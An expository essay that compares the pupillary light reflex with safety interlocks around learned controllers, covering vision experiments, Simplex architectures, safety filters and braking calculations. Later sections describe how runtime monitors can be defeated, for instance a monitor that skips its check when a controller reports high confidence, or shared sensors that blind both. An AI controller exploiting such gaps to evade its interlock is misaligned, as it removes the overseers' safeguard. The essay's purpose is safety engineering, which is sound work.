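Genetic experiments can remove one type of light sensor and leave the rest of the eye largely intact. They began by accident in the 1920s, when Clyde Keeler noticed that the pupils of mice with an inherited loss of rods still reacted to light. Critics replied that the mice probably had some working rods or cones left. *Chromatic Pupillometry Methods for Assessing Photoreceptor Health in Retinal and Optic Nerve Diseases* (Rukmini, Milea and Gooley, 2019) reports that researchers answered this objection decades later by breeding mice with no rods or cones, whose pupils still narrowed in response to light.

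| What the mice lack | Pupil in dim light | Pupil in bright light | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rods and cones | No response | Narrows | Lost |
| Melanopsin, but not the cells that contain it | Narrows | Narrows, then widens again within minutes | Largely kept |
| The melanopsin cells themselves | Little response | Little response | Largely kept |
| Rods, cones and melanopsin | No response | No response | Lost |

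Cells that normally contain melanopsin can still pass on signals from rods and cones when the pigment is missing. *A visual circuit uses complementary mechanisms to support transient and sustained pupil constriction* reports that mice without melanopsin had a normal first response but lost half of the constriction in about four minutes. After an hour, they had almost none, even in light of 10,000 lux, roughly the brightness of a cloudy day outdoors. If the cells themselves are lost, signals from rods and cones lose their main route to the pupil. According to *The evolution of irradiance detection*, removing rods, cones and melanopsin together abolished every response to light that researchers tested.

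Mice without rods and cones lose sight but keep a pupillary reflex in bright light, while mice without melanopsin cells keep sight but lose most of the reflex. Together, these results are a double dissociation within the retina.

A developing animal can compensate for a missing part, so a mouse born with a mutation may not show what the part normally does. To avoid this, two groups used a toxin to kill the rods and cones of adult mice, but they got conflicting results. In *Classical Photoreceptors Are Primarily Responsible for the Pupillary Light Reflex in Mouse* (2016), Jain, Srivastava and colleagues found that even the brightest light shrank the pupil's area by only about 30% in the toxin-treated mice, compared with about 70% in normal mice. Mice that had lost their rods and cones early in life responded almost normally to bright light. They also had a higher proportion of the melanopsin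 cells that drive the pupil, which suggests that their retinas had compensated.

Bohl, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Pivotal roles of melanopsin containing retinal ganglion cells in pupillary light reflex*, used the same toxin and found a full response to bright light, which started slightly late but then progressed faster than in normal mice. Among other differences, Jain and colleagues sedated their mice and used white light, while Bohl and colleagues held theirs awake and used green. It is unclear which difference matters, so it remains uncertain how much of the bright-light response melanopsin can supply alone. Both groups agree that without rods and cones the reflex fails in dim light.

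Engineers face a similar problem when they want to know what one part of a learned controller does. If they retrain the controller without that part, the rest may learn to compensate. Disconnecting the part after training shows more directly what it does.

### What drugs separate

Drugs have an advantage over injuries and mutations because their effects wear off, so researchers can compare the same animal or person before, during and after the drug acts.

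Tropicamide, which opticians use to widen the pupil for an eye examination, works like atropine but wears off within hours. It disables the iris sphincter and leaves the path to the visual cortex intact. People can still see, although glare bothers them and close objects blur because the drug also relaxes the muscle that focuses the lens. The drug blocks only the last step of the reflex, so it does not show that the reflex and sight use different pathways in the brain. Blocking the iris would have the same effect even if they shared every nerve cell.

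Zaidi and colleagues used a similar drug, cyclopentolate, to dilate the pupils of a 56-year-old blind man without working rods or cones. Exposure to blue light for 6.5 hours at night still cut his melatonin, a hormone that normally rises in the dark, by 57%. Green light had no such effect. Signals from his melanopsin cells were evidently still reaching his brain while the drug acted on his irises.

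AA92593 acts at the other end of the reflex, on melanopsin, a pigment that detects light with the help of retinal, a small molecule made from vitamin A. *Molecular basis underlying the specificity of an antagonist AA92593 for mammalian melanopsins* (Obayashi, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug competes with retinal for its place in the pigment and does not affect rods and cones. In cultured cells, about 1 micromolar of the drug halved the response of human melanopsin, and about 3 micromolar did the same for mouse melanopsin.

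Blocking melanopsin in this way reduces the pupil's response to bright light by only 10% to 15% in otherwise normal mice, according to Jain and colleagues. The blocker removes only one input, and rods and cones can still drive the reflex through the same cells. It therefore separates melanopsin's contribution from that of the other receptors, but it doesn't separate the reflex from sight.

Anaesthetics come closer to separating the reflex from awareness. The sedated mice in Jain and colleagues' experiments had been given ketamine and xylazine to keep them from struggling, and their pupils still responded to light. People under general anaesthesia usually keep a light reflex too, though it is weaker and slower. They cannot be aware of the light, but the weaker reflex shows that the drug also affects the midbrain circuit.

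Opioids such as morphine have almost the reverse effect. They reduce the inhibition of the pupil's motor neurons, so the pupils can shrink to pinpoints in someone who is awake and can see. Light then causes little further movement, largely because the pupils have little room left to narrow, so the reflex can look lost even when it is intact. Someone unconscious from an overdose can also have pinpoint pupils, so pupil size is a poor guide to awareness.

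### Testing an interlock, and losing it unnoticed

A doctor can test the light reflex in someone who cannot report seeing anything. Engineers can likewise trigger a separate interlock while the learned controller is switched off, so the result does not depend on what the controller has learned.

Such a test can still miss a working reflex. The penlight was too weak or too brief to show the 87-year-old woman's reflex, but a brighter, longer light revealed it. A test of an interlock should reproduce the conditions in which the interlock has to act. The near response in Parinaud's syndrome could cause the opposite mistake. A doctor who only asked the patient to look at a nearby finger would see the pupils narrow and might assume the light reflex worked. Similarly, pressing a robot's stop button tests the brakes but not the sensor that should trigger them.

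A drawback of separation is that when a mechanism fails alone, the failure can go unnoticed. People do not feel their pupils move, and the visual fields of Binda and colleagues' patients showed no sign of the missing reflex. Similarly, if a robot's interlock failed, its controller could keep performing every task as well as before, and the fault might be discovered only at the next inspection or in an accident.

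Designers can reduce this risk by making the machine stop when the interlock itself fails. Many interlocks let the machine run only while they receive a continuous signal, so a broken wire shuts it down. By contrast, when damage to the oculomotor nerve stops the iris from controlling how much light enters the eye, the pupil stays wide and lets in more light.

### One injury that removes both

The double dissociation applies only after the two pathways separate. Their independence beyond that point cannot protect against a common-cause failure in the retina or optic nerve, which they share.

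A simple calculation shows how much a shared part matters. Suppose that the parts used only by a controller have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and that the same is true of the parts used only by its interlock. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now give the two systems a shared sensor with a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance of losing both becomes

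0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. That is eleven times as high, even though the sensor is ten times as reliable as either set of separate parts. Making the separate parts better would barely help, because the sensor accounts for most of the risk. A second sensor of its own would remove that particular weakness from the interlock.

Having two eyes gives the reflex some protection, because light in either eye narrows both pupils. But the second eye helps only if the same cause does not damage both. Glaucoma, which kills retinal ganglion cells, often affects both eyes, and Rukmini and colleagues report that it also weakens the melanopsin response.

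Sight and the pupil reflex share a nerve, but a disease can harm one more than the other. In some inherited diseases that damage mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, sight can fail while the pupils still react fairly well. Kelbsch and colleagues attribute this "pupil sparing" to melanopsin cells, which survive the damage better than other ganglion cells. In optic neuritis, inflammation of the optic nerve, the pupil's response can suffer more than sight does. Using different kinds of components can therefore protect against some shared causes of failure, though not against a severed nerve.

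The slow loss of ganglion cells after a cortical stroke is a different danger. The injury begins in the visual pathway, beyond the point where it separates from the reflex pathway, and then spreads back to the retina, which both need. An interlock can be vulnerable in the same way if a fault in the main controller can overload their shared power supply or damage their shared sensor.

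## Can the rest of the brain override or retrain the reflex?

The part of the circuit that serves the pupil and not sight can still receive signals from the cortex. Ebitz and Moore (2019), in *Both a Gauge and a Filter*, point out that two cortical areas that direct gaze and attention send fibres to the pretectum, which belongs to this part of the circuit. Whether this undermines the comparison with an interlock depends on whether the cortex can override or retrain the reflex, or only modulate it.

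The direction of the influence also matters. If a thought narrows the pupil when the light has not changed, that is like an interlock tripping when nothing is wrong, which is usually a nuisance rather than a danger. The reflex fails as a safeguard only if something keeps the pupil wide in bright light, and few experiments have tested for that. *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* reviews 258 studies, 242 of which measured people's pupils during mental or emotional activity, but it lists only three of those 242 as finding a weaker light reflex.

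### A century of attempts to condition the pupil

In classical conditioning, a neutral signal comes to trigger a reflex because it has repeatedly preceded the reflex's natural trigger. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the smell of food, began to salivate at a bell after he had rung it before enough of their meals. If the pupil could learn in this way, a tone that regularly came before a flash would eventually narrow the pupil without any light.

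Niehorster et al. (2022), in *No evidence of conditioning of pupillary constriction despite overtraining*, trace attempts to condition the pupil's response back to 1922. Cason reported that year that he had switched on a light, sounded a tone as the pupil narrowed, and later seen the pupil narrow at the tone alone. Hudgins and Baker reported similar results in the 1930s. Steckle and Renshaw tried to replicate Hudgins's result and failed. Most others who tried to condition the response over the next twenty years also failed, although two groups suspected conditioning in some of their subjects.

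Young (1958) blamed the positive results on poor measurements, since measuring a pupil was difficult at the time. In some earlier reports, the supposedly learned constriction was twice as large as the constriction to light, which is hard to believe. Experimenters had also failed to control the time between the signal and the measurement. Young recorded the pupil with a camera and found no conditioning, even when he replaced the light with a shift of focus to a near object or with an electric shock.

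Others had more success with shocks. In 1957 Gerall and colleagues reported conditioning the pupil to widen, and in 1986 Borrego and Gardner reported conditioning it to narrow. But shocks are frightening, and fear itself changes the size of the pupil, so a person's pupils may react to a signal they have learned to dread even though the light reflex has not changed. Niehorster et al. suspect that emotion also explains the early successes with light.

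They repeated the experiment with a modern eye tracker and far more training than most earlier studies. Ten people each completed 2 to 12 sessions, hearing 100 one-second tones per session. A half-second flash immediately followed 75 of the tones. The other 25 came alone, to test whether the tone itself had come to affect the pupil. The flash narrowed the pupil by about 2 millimetres.

For each tone played alone, the researchers compared the smallest pupil size in the next two seconds with the size just before the tone. The average difference was −0.23 millimetres in the first session and −0.19 in the last. Both figures are negative probably because pupil size fluctuates constantly, and the lowest point of a fluctuating signal is nearly always below its starting level. If the tone had come to narrow the pupil, the drop should have been larger in the last session than in the first, but it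 was slightly smaller.

The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.176, so the results were about 5.7 times as probable if no conditioning had occurred as if some had. Niehorster et al. call this moderate evidence. Their confidence interval is a better guide to how much learning they could have missed. Its upper limit is an extra constriction of about 0.05 millimetres, which is less than 3% of the response to the flash.

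The study tested only ten people, and just two of them completed all 12 sessions. The flash always came one second after the tone, an interval that works well for conditioning blinks but might not suit the pupil. Because the lone tones were scattered through each session, comparing the first and last sessions would miss any learning that was complete within the first few minutes. A comparison group that heard tones and saw flashes at unrelated times would have helped.

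More importantly for safety, the experiment tested whether a new signal can trigger the reflex. An interlock that gained an extra trigger would stop the machine too often, but one that lost its original trigger would not stop it at all. A century of experiments with tones and bells have hardly tested whether the reflex can lose its original trigger.

### Can the pupil unlearn its response to light?

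The simplest form of unlearning is habituation, in which a response fades because a harmless stimulus keeps recurring. People who move next to a railway, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. If the pupil habituated to light, repeated harmless flashes would gradually weaken the reflex.

Repeated flashes seem at first to retrain the reflex. Loewenfeld (1993), in *Reflex Integration*, describes experiments with moderately bright one-second flashes separated by three seconds of darkness. After enough flashes, the response could shrink to "virtual extinction". One man who had been awake for 32 hours hardly responded by the 34th flash.

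Most of this decline has a simpler explanation than learning. Three seconds is too short for the pupil to widen fully again, so it is a little smaller at each flash, until it has almost no room left to narrow. Dim flashes cause no decline because their effect fades before the next one. In habituation, by contrast, responses to weak stimuli usually fade fastest. The retina also changes, and *Impact of repeated short light exposures on sustained pupil responses* stresses the role of adaptation in the different light receptors.

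The decline is also too brief to count as retraining, which would be a lasting change. When a sudden loud sound woke the exhausted man, his pupils widened at once and reacted well to the next flashes. A rested person's reflexes recover in the same way.

None of these experiments was a serious attempt to train the reflex away, which would require researchers to present well-spaced flashes for days and then test people after a night's rest. Ordinary life comes close to that experiment. People go through countless harmless changes in brightness over several decades, and doctors can still count on finding the reflex. In old age, pupils become smaller and respond less, but Loewenfeld attributes this to weakening nerve signals, not to experience.

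### Reflexes that experience does change

The pupil resists training more than most reflexes do. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people and many animals begin to blink at the tone, timed so that the lid is closed when the puff arrives. Much of this learning depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which fine-tunes movement. In rabbits, damage to one small part of it eliminates the learned blink but not the blink to the puff itself. Training therefore adds a second route to the same muscle and leaves the original reflex in place.

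Conditioned blinks are hard to study in humans because people can also blink on purpose, so an experimenter cannot be sure that a well-timed blink is conditioned. This was one reason Niehorster et al. studied the pupil, which most people cannot control at will.

The vestibulo-ocular reflex can be retrained more deeply than the pupillary light reflex. It keeps the view steady by turning the eyes in the opposite direction to each head movement. It starts within about a hundredth of a second, too soon for vision to guide it, so its strength has to be right in advance. Strong new glasses change how far the image moves when the head turns, so the reflex no longer matches and the world seems to move. Over the following hours and days, the cerebellum adjusts the reflex until the view is steady again. After people wear prisms that swap left and right for weeks, the reflex can even reverse, so that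 their eyes turn in the same direction as the head.

That adjustment depends on an error signal, the slip of the image across the retina. The pupil has no equally obvious error signal. A pupil that is half a millimetre too wide makes the image slightly brighter and less sharp, which may be too vague an error to learn from. This is only a plausible guess at why the pupil differs.

The vestibulo-ocular reflex is faster than the pupillary light reflex, just as automatic, and has a similarly short path through the brainstem, yet a learning system adjusts it throughout life. Saying that a safety mechanism "works like a reflex" therefore leaves open whether training can change it. A robot's braking response could have a fixed trigger and a separate path while a trained module kept adjusting how hard the robot brakes. If that module learned from the wrong error signal, the brakes could become too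 weak even if the trigger stayed the same.

### Attention and imagined light

Modulation of the reflex is much easier to find than retraining. The patients with Parinaud's syndrome and their controls had smaller pupils when they attended to a bright disc than to a dark one, without looking at either. In a similar experiment described in *New Light on the Mind's Eye* (Mathôt and Van der Stigchel, 2015), the difference appeared about 0.6 seconds after a voice told people which side of a screen to attend to.

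Awareness has a similar effect. When each eye sees a different image, people usually perceive the two in turn, and the pupil narrows as perception switches to the brighter one. It also narrows slightly when people imagine something bright. *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* reports that the word "lamp" produces smaller pupils than the word "night".

These effects are small. Ebitz and Moore put the effect of attention on the response to light at about a tenth of a millimetre. Suppose a light would normally narrow a pupil from 5 millimetres to 3, and inattention weakens the response by a tenth of a millimetre. The pupil then stops at 3.1 millimetres and admits about 7% more light. An interlock with a reasonable safety margin could tolerate variation on that scale.

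In *Pupil constrictions to photographs of the sun*, Binda, Pereverzeva and Murray (2013) report what they call an override of the normal response to dimming, though in the harmless direction. They showed people pictures of the sun that slightly reduced the total light from the screen, and their pupils narrowed when they should have widened. This result gives no reason to think that a picture of a dark room could hold the pupil open under a bright lamp.

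### Fear, noise and sleepiness

Fear weakens the reflex, which is the change that matters for safety. In a series of experiments on anxiety, volunteers sometimes expected a mild electric shock to a nerve in the arm and sometimes knew that none would come. When they expected a shock, their pupils were wider before each test light and narrowed less in response to it. The effect appeared before anyone had received a shock, so the warning alone was enough to cause it.

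Understanding a warning depends on the cortex and on learning, so the learned parts of the brain can weaken the reflex indirectly, through fear. Conditioning may not be able to attach a new trigger to the reflex, but experience can determine which situations weaken it. Mental arithmetic can also reduce the response. The pupil still narrowed in all these cases.

A sudden noise can briefly block the reflex completely. Loewenfeld describes a 25-year-old medical student, exhausted after weeks of studying for his final exams, who was almost asleep by the 24th flash of a test. He did not respond to the 25th flash, which came immediately after a loud sound, but his pupils reacted well again four seconds later. Fright also suppressed the reflex in a rat, and Loewenfeld notes that sudden stimuli easily block it in young animals and children.

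This is an override in the strict sense, because the light was on and the pupil did not constrict. It lasted for a single flash of moderate brightness, in a very tired man, and was closer to one automatic reaction interrupting another than to a decision that prevented a reflex. Still, it shows that something in the brain can stop the response. Arousal acts on the same motor neurons as light, so it can compete with the light at the end of the pathway.

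An engineer would find this worrying in an interlock, because the reflex is weakest when a person is startled or afraid, which is often when they are in danger. The weakening is tolerable in the eye because the pupil does little to protect it in an emergency anyway, and a wide pupil may help someone spot a threat in poor light. Neither reason would justify an emergency brake that weakened whenever the main controller was under heavy load.

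Slower changes, such as growing sleepiness, also affect the response. *Circadian and wake-dependent effects on the pupil light reflex* reports that the constriction that persists after a blue light, a sign of melanopsin activity, varies with the body clock. Two tests of the same healthy person at different hours may therefore give different results. For this reason, Loewenfeld advises doctors to call a pupil abnormal only when it can never produce a normal response.

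### Stimulating the cortex directly

Experiments on attention do not show how the cortex affects the reflex. To find out, Ebitz and Moore applied weak electric currents to the frontal eye field, an area that helps steer the eyes, in two rhesus monkeys (*Selective Modulation of the Pupil Light Reflex by Microstimulation of Prefrontal Cortex*, 2017). A strong enough current there makes the eyes jump to a particular place, and a weaker one draws attention to that place without moving the eyes. On average, the researchers used less than half the current needed for an eye movement.

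The monkeys looked at a central point while a light sometimes flashed to one side. Stimulation began 40 milliseconds before the flash and lasted 100 milliseconds. The pupil narrowed more than usual when the flash appeared at the place the stimulated cells represent, and less than usual when it appeared on the opposite side. Both monkeys showed both changes, which were roughly 1% of the pupil's size before the flash, or less.

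When no light appeared, the stimulation didn't change the pupil's size in this task, so it seems to have altered how strongly the circuit responded to light rather than simply widening or narrowing the pupil. The effect required precise timing and disappeared when the flash came 80 or 160 milliseconds after the stimulation began. The currents were deliberately weak, so the experiment doesn't show the largest effect the frontal eye field could have.

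The parietal cortex also has some influence. In *Dopamine influences attentional rate modulation in Macaque posterior parietal cortex*, van Kempen, Brandt and colleagues (2022) released tiny amounts of dopamine, or of a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, into this area in two monkeys. Both substances slightly weakened the pupil's response to the appearance of a stimulus, but the monkeys responded as quickly as before in their task.

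Ebitz and Moore compare the arrangement to a subsumption architecture, a design for robots that Rodney Brooks proposed in 1986. Simple circuits connect sensors to actions, and engineers add higher layers that adjust those circuits without replacing them. If a higher layer breaks down, the simple circuit keeps working, which suits a safety mechanism well.

The other part of Brooks's design suits an interlock badly, because a higher layer in his robots can also suppress what a lower one does. The frontal eye field can likewise weaken the pupil's response as well as strengthen it. An interlock could safely accept signals from a learned controller that made it act earlier or more strongly, though this would cause some needless stops. Unlike the pupil's circuit, it should not accept signals that weaken its response.

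### A man who moves his pupils at will

In a work published posthumously in 1664, Descartes pointed out that people cannot narrow their pupils at will. They can do so only indirectly, by looking at something close. Most later reports of voluntary control turned out to involve a similar trick, such as shifting focus, imagining a bright scene or becoming excited.

A 23-year-old psychology student at Ulm University may be an exception, able to constrict and dilate his pupils directly at will. Eberhardt, Grön and colleagues (2021), in *Direct voluntary control of pupil constriction and dilation*, report that he discovered the ability at about 16, while trying to relax his eyes after long sessions of computer games. He says he feels the muscles in his eyes and moves them directly. He can do it while holding a conversation.

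The researchers measured his left pupil, which was about 5 millimetres wide at the start of each trial. They compared the changes he could make at will with the effects of the usual influences on the pupil.

| What changed | Average peak change in diameter |
|---|---|
| The screen became brighter | 1.5 mm narrower |
| The screen became darker | 1.3 mm wider |
| He looked at a bead 30 cm away instead of 60 cm | 0.55 mm narrower |
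| He multiplied numbers in his head | 0.2 mm wider |
| He narrowed the pupil at will | 2.4 mm narrower |
| He widened the pupil at will | 0.8 mm wider |

Arousal is an unlikely explanation for the widening. Mental arithmetic widened his pupils only a quarter as much, and the electrical conductance of his skin, which rises with arousal, hardly changed. Brain scans showed more activity in frontal areas involved in planning and starting movements when he changed his pupils on command than when the screen changed them.

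The narrowing is harder to interpret because the focus of his eye also shifted by almost 8 dioptres, a large change towards near vision. This suggests that he was using at least part of the normal response to close objects. Eberhardt and colleagues reply that the closest distance at which he could read fine detail moved from about 12 centimetres to about 7, which is closer than his lens alone should allow. They argue that only a smaller pupil could explain this, but the extra focusing effort may have contributed. They accept that he may be using an indirect method that neither he nor they have recognised.

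His ability to narrow his pupil is more striking, but only his ability to widen it could counteract the light reflex. Nobody tested whether it does. The screen's brightness stayed constant while he changed his pupil size at will, and he didn't try to control his pupil size when the brightness changed.

A rough calculation suggests that in such a test, the brighter screen alone would narrow his pupil from 4.96 to 3.46 millimetres and cut the light entering his eye by about half. If his voluntary widening simply added 0.8 millimetres, the pupil would stop at 4.26 millimetres and still cut the light by about a quarter, so he would have weakened the reflex considerably without abolishing it. The two effects may not combine this simply, and sunlight, which is far brighter than a computer screen, would drive the reflex harder.

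### Training people to control their pupils

One man with a rare ability is weak evidence of what the brain can usually do. Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, tried to teach the skill to ordinary volunteers. On each of three days, participants tried to widen their pupils in 30 trials and narrow them in another 30, with each attempt lasting 15 seconds. They might imagine something frightening or joyful to widen their pupils, or think of a safe place and concentrate on their breathing to narrow them.

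A circle on the screen grew and shrank with the trained participants' pupils, so they could see which mental methods worked. The screen's overall brightness stayed constant, so the display did not change pupil size. The control group practised the same methods but saw a recording of someone else's circle. The researchers analysed 27 people in each group.

The trained group learned to produce a clearly larger difference between wide and narrow pupils, and kept the skill when the circle no longer followed their pupils. A separate group of 25 people also improved after similar training. Narrowing was harder and emerged gradually over the three days, while both groups could widen their pupils to some extent.

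They had mainly learned to control their level of arousal. Their heart rates changed along with their pupils, and brain scans showed more activity in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that regulates alertness, when they widened their pupils than when they narrowed them. The training helped them use an existing pathway to the pupil better, but it did not change how the pupil responds to light.

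Like the study of the student from Ulm, this one kept the lighting constant, so neither is evidence that anyone can suppress the light response. Trained people might well be able to weaken it, since fear and arousal do. A simple, direct test would be to ask someone who has learned to widen their pupils to do so while a light comes on, at several brightnesses, and compare this with their response to the same lights when they make no effort.

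### Which claims survive?

The claim that the reflex is not learned is well supported. In premature babies, the pupils begin to react to light at the equivalent of roughly 30 to 35 weeks of pregnancy, when the babies have had little chance to learn from it. The failure of conditioning is weaker evidence, because an unlearned reflex such as the blink can still acquire new triggers.

No known training abolishes the pupillary light reflex. Repeated flashes weaken it only briefly, and a lifetime of harmless light does not remove it. But researchers have put far more effort into adding a trigger than into removing the original one, so the conditioning experiments do not prove that no training could abolish the reflex.

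The rest of the brain can override the reflex. A loud noise has blocked it for a moment, and fear regularly weakens it. Nobody has shown a person deliberately holding their pupils wide in strong light, but this is weak evidence that people can't, since those best able to try have not been asked to.

The pupillary light reflex has no guaranteed minimum response, and a noise such as a slamming door can briefly suppress it completely. An interlock should meet a stricter standard. Its designers can specify the weakest response they will accept, such as a minimum braking force, and test it under the strongest interference the controller can produce.

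## What puts an interlock outside a learned controller?

A sudden noise can stop the pupil's response because arousal acts on the same motor neurons as light. Engineers can avoid this weakness, since they choose where every signal in a machine goes. Five conditions together put an interlock outside a learned controller:

1. Training cannot change the interlock's parameters.
2. The interlock has the last word at the actuator, the motor or brake that carries out the action.
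3. Its sensors do not depend on the controller.
4. The controller cannot steer the system into states where the interlock is blind or too late.
5. The interlock has a safe fallback, something it can do that keeps the system out of danger.

A design can meet four of these and still fail to prevent an accident.

### Simplex and the safety filter

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers try out a new controller on running equipment without first proving it safe. The new controller, capable but unverified, normally runs the system, while a simple, thoroughly analysed backup stands by. A monitor switches control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

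Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely on the end of a motor-driven arm and must be kept upright. The capable controller was a small neural network. The backup set the motor voltage by multiplying the pendulum's two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers.

Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined the same four measurements into an index. A value near 0 meant that the rod was almost upright and still. A value of 1 marked the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover, and the backup took over when the index exceeded it. The network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time, so a crashed network would trigger the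 backup too. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control of it, the backup rebalanced it, and the network resumed.

Researchers still recommend this arrangement for machines that run on much larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that formal verification does not scale to such models. They propose verifying the parts around the model instead, and using a Simplex arrangement to control the machine while it runs.

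Engineers write a safety filter as a function:

executed action = φ(state, proposed action)

The function φ returns the proposed action unchanged if that action keeps the system in the safe set. The safe set contains the states from which some available action can still prevent failure, now and later. Otherwise, φ returns a safe action, usually the one closest to the proposal. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses this form for race cars. Any controller can supply the proposal, because φ takes only the proposal and the car's state as input. Simplex is the special case in which φ returns either the proposal or the backup controller's action.

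Some filters also use a known backup manoeuvre to decide what is safe. They predict whether the manoeuvre would still work if the system switched to it after the proposed action, and they allow the action if it would. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the states in which each one does not intervene.

Both approaches have drawbacks. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that filters can chatter, making rapid corrections back and forth, while Simplex can let the learned controller operate only within the region from which its backup can recover. They enlarge that region by letting the monitor choose among several backups.

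### Stopping a car in time

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². From a speed of v, it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres here. It also covers 20 metres for every second that passes before the brakes respond. With a delay of τ seconds, the interlock must therefore act when the wall is still

20τ + 25

metres away. That is 25.2 metres with a delay of 10 milliseconds, as in the Unitree G1's contact reflex, and 29 metres with 200 milliseconds, which is still slightly faster than the pupil. If the designers assume 10 milliseconds but the software takes 200, the car hits the wall at 7.8 m/s.

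The formula assumes the car keeps a constant speed during the delay, but a learned controller might accelerate. At 3 m/s², the car would reach 20.6 m/s within 200 milliseconds, and the interlock would have to act at 30.6 metres. If it acted at 29 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 5 m/s. Designers therefore have to allow for the worst command the controller can give during the delay.

A Simplex monitor would not intervene until the last moment and would then brake fully. Many filters act more gradually by using a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that such a filter limits how quickly the system can approach unsafe states.

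For the car, ignoring delay, the number could be the spare distance b = d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the car's speed. Suppose the filter lets b fall by at most b metres per second. At 20 m/s, it then allows a constant speed when the wall is 45 metres away, requires braking of at least 4 m/s² at 35 metres, and requires the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres.

All these calculations depend on the measured distance. Suppose the interlock and the controller share a sensor that overstates the distance by 5 metres. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the interlock acts when the sensor reads 29 metres, but the wall is really 24 metres away. After the delay, 20 metres remain for a stop that needs 25, and the car hits the wall at

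√(2 × 8 × 5) ≈ 8.9 m/s

or about 32 km/h. The controller has the same false reading, so it has no reason to brake earlier. If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 metres, they can make the interlock act at 34. Without such a limit, a separate sensor is the better protection.

### Sensors that the controller cannot blind or outrun

Nesti and colleagues also built an interlock for a small wheeled rover with a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They divided the rover's computer into two isolated parts. The safe part read the LiDAR directly and sent the distances to the part that ran the neural network. Only the network's part used the camera, so neither a camera fault nor a network error could change the interlock's measurements.

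However, the network also used the LiDAR distances to steer, so a LiDAR fault could mislead both parts. They also shared a circuit board and ran the same version of Linux, which creates another possible common-cause failure. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants is a software fault in every identical copy. The usual defence is to use different designs. The pendulum came closer to this, because its monitor and its network ran on different operating systems.

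Chen's backup reflex for robot arms depends on its controller much more directly. Retraining the policy can change the internal activity that the reflex reads and make those readings meaningless, even if nobody changes the reflex.

Safety standards generally forbid the safety layer from using information from unverified learned components. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes self-driving cars needlessly cautious, and they set out conditions for exceptions. In their example, the safety layer detects obstacles with its own LiDAR program but takes the lane boundaries from a learned lane detector. The lane detector and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other, so a fault in one does not spread to the other. Glare on a shared camera could still make both fail at once, and the safety layer might then ignore a real obstacle because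 the false boundaries put the obstacle outside the lane.

Even a separate sensor has a limited range, and a controller can outrun it. Bansal and colleagues' LiDAR program guarantees detection only if an obstacle is tall enough for its distance, and the required height increases with distance. For an obstacle of a given height, the guarantee therefore has a maximum range, which sets a maximum safe speed. If the range is 25 metres and the delay is 200 milliseconds, the car can stop in time only if

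0.2v + v²/16 ≤ 25

which gives a limit of about 18.5 m/s. At 20 m/s the interlock would brake correctly and still be too late. It has to enforce the speed limit in advance, even when the road looks empty.

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action can seem to break no rule and still lead to a state in which failure is unavoidable. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, warns that engineers often confuse states in which nothing has gone wrong yet with states from which the backup can recover. A car 20 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent a crash, and swerving might do so only if the interlock's backup can steer.

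The pendulum's monitor had a gap of this kind. It checked only the current state, so one bad command could in principle move the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues knew that the monitor should predict the next state, but they left this out because computing power was limited, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Leaving out the prediction would be riskier with a less thoroughly tested controller.

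### Who has the last word?

On the rover, only the safe part of the computer could command the motors. The network wrote its commands into a memory buffer, and the safe part read them and controlled which ones reached the motors. When an obstacle entered the outermost of three zones, the safe part capped the speed at 1.5 m/s. An obstacle in the middle zone lowered the cap to 1 m/s, and one in the innermost zone stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the safe part ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, the researchers imitated a cyber-attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The safe part cut the speed wherever the rover got too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course.

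A second connection to the motors would defeat this arrangement, but an interlock can also lose final control through its own rules. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reports high confidence is then never checked. Such a rule might seem a sensible way to avoid needless stops, and a wiring diagram would not show the gap.

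Wan and colleagues show that an interlock can safely narrow its list of permitted actions to those the controller also suggests. Bansal and colleagues also send information from the safety layer back to the controller. When the safety layer rejects an action, the controller receives the limits that the action broke and gets one more try. The new action has to pass the same check, and if it fails, the safety layer uses its own action.

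### When stopping is dangerous

The rover could simply stop, as most factory machines can, but the pendulum's backup had to keep balancing the rod, which falls over if the motor stops. A walking robot has the same problem. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. As a rough guide, if a rigid rod about 1.3 metres tall tips over from rest, its top hits the floor at about 6 m/s.

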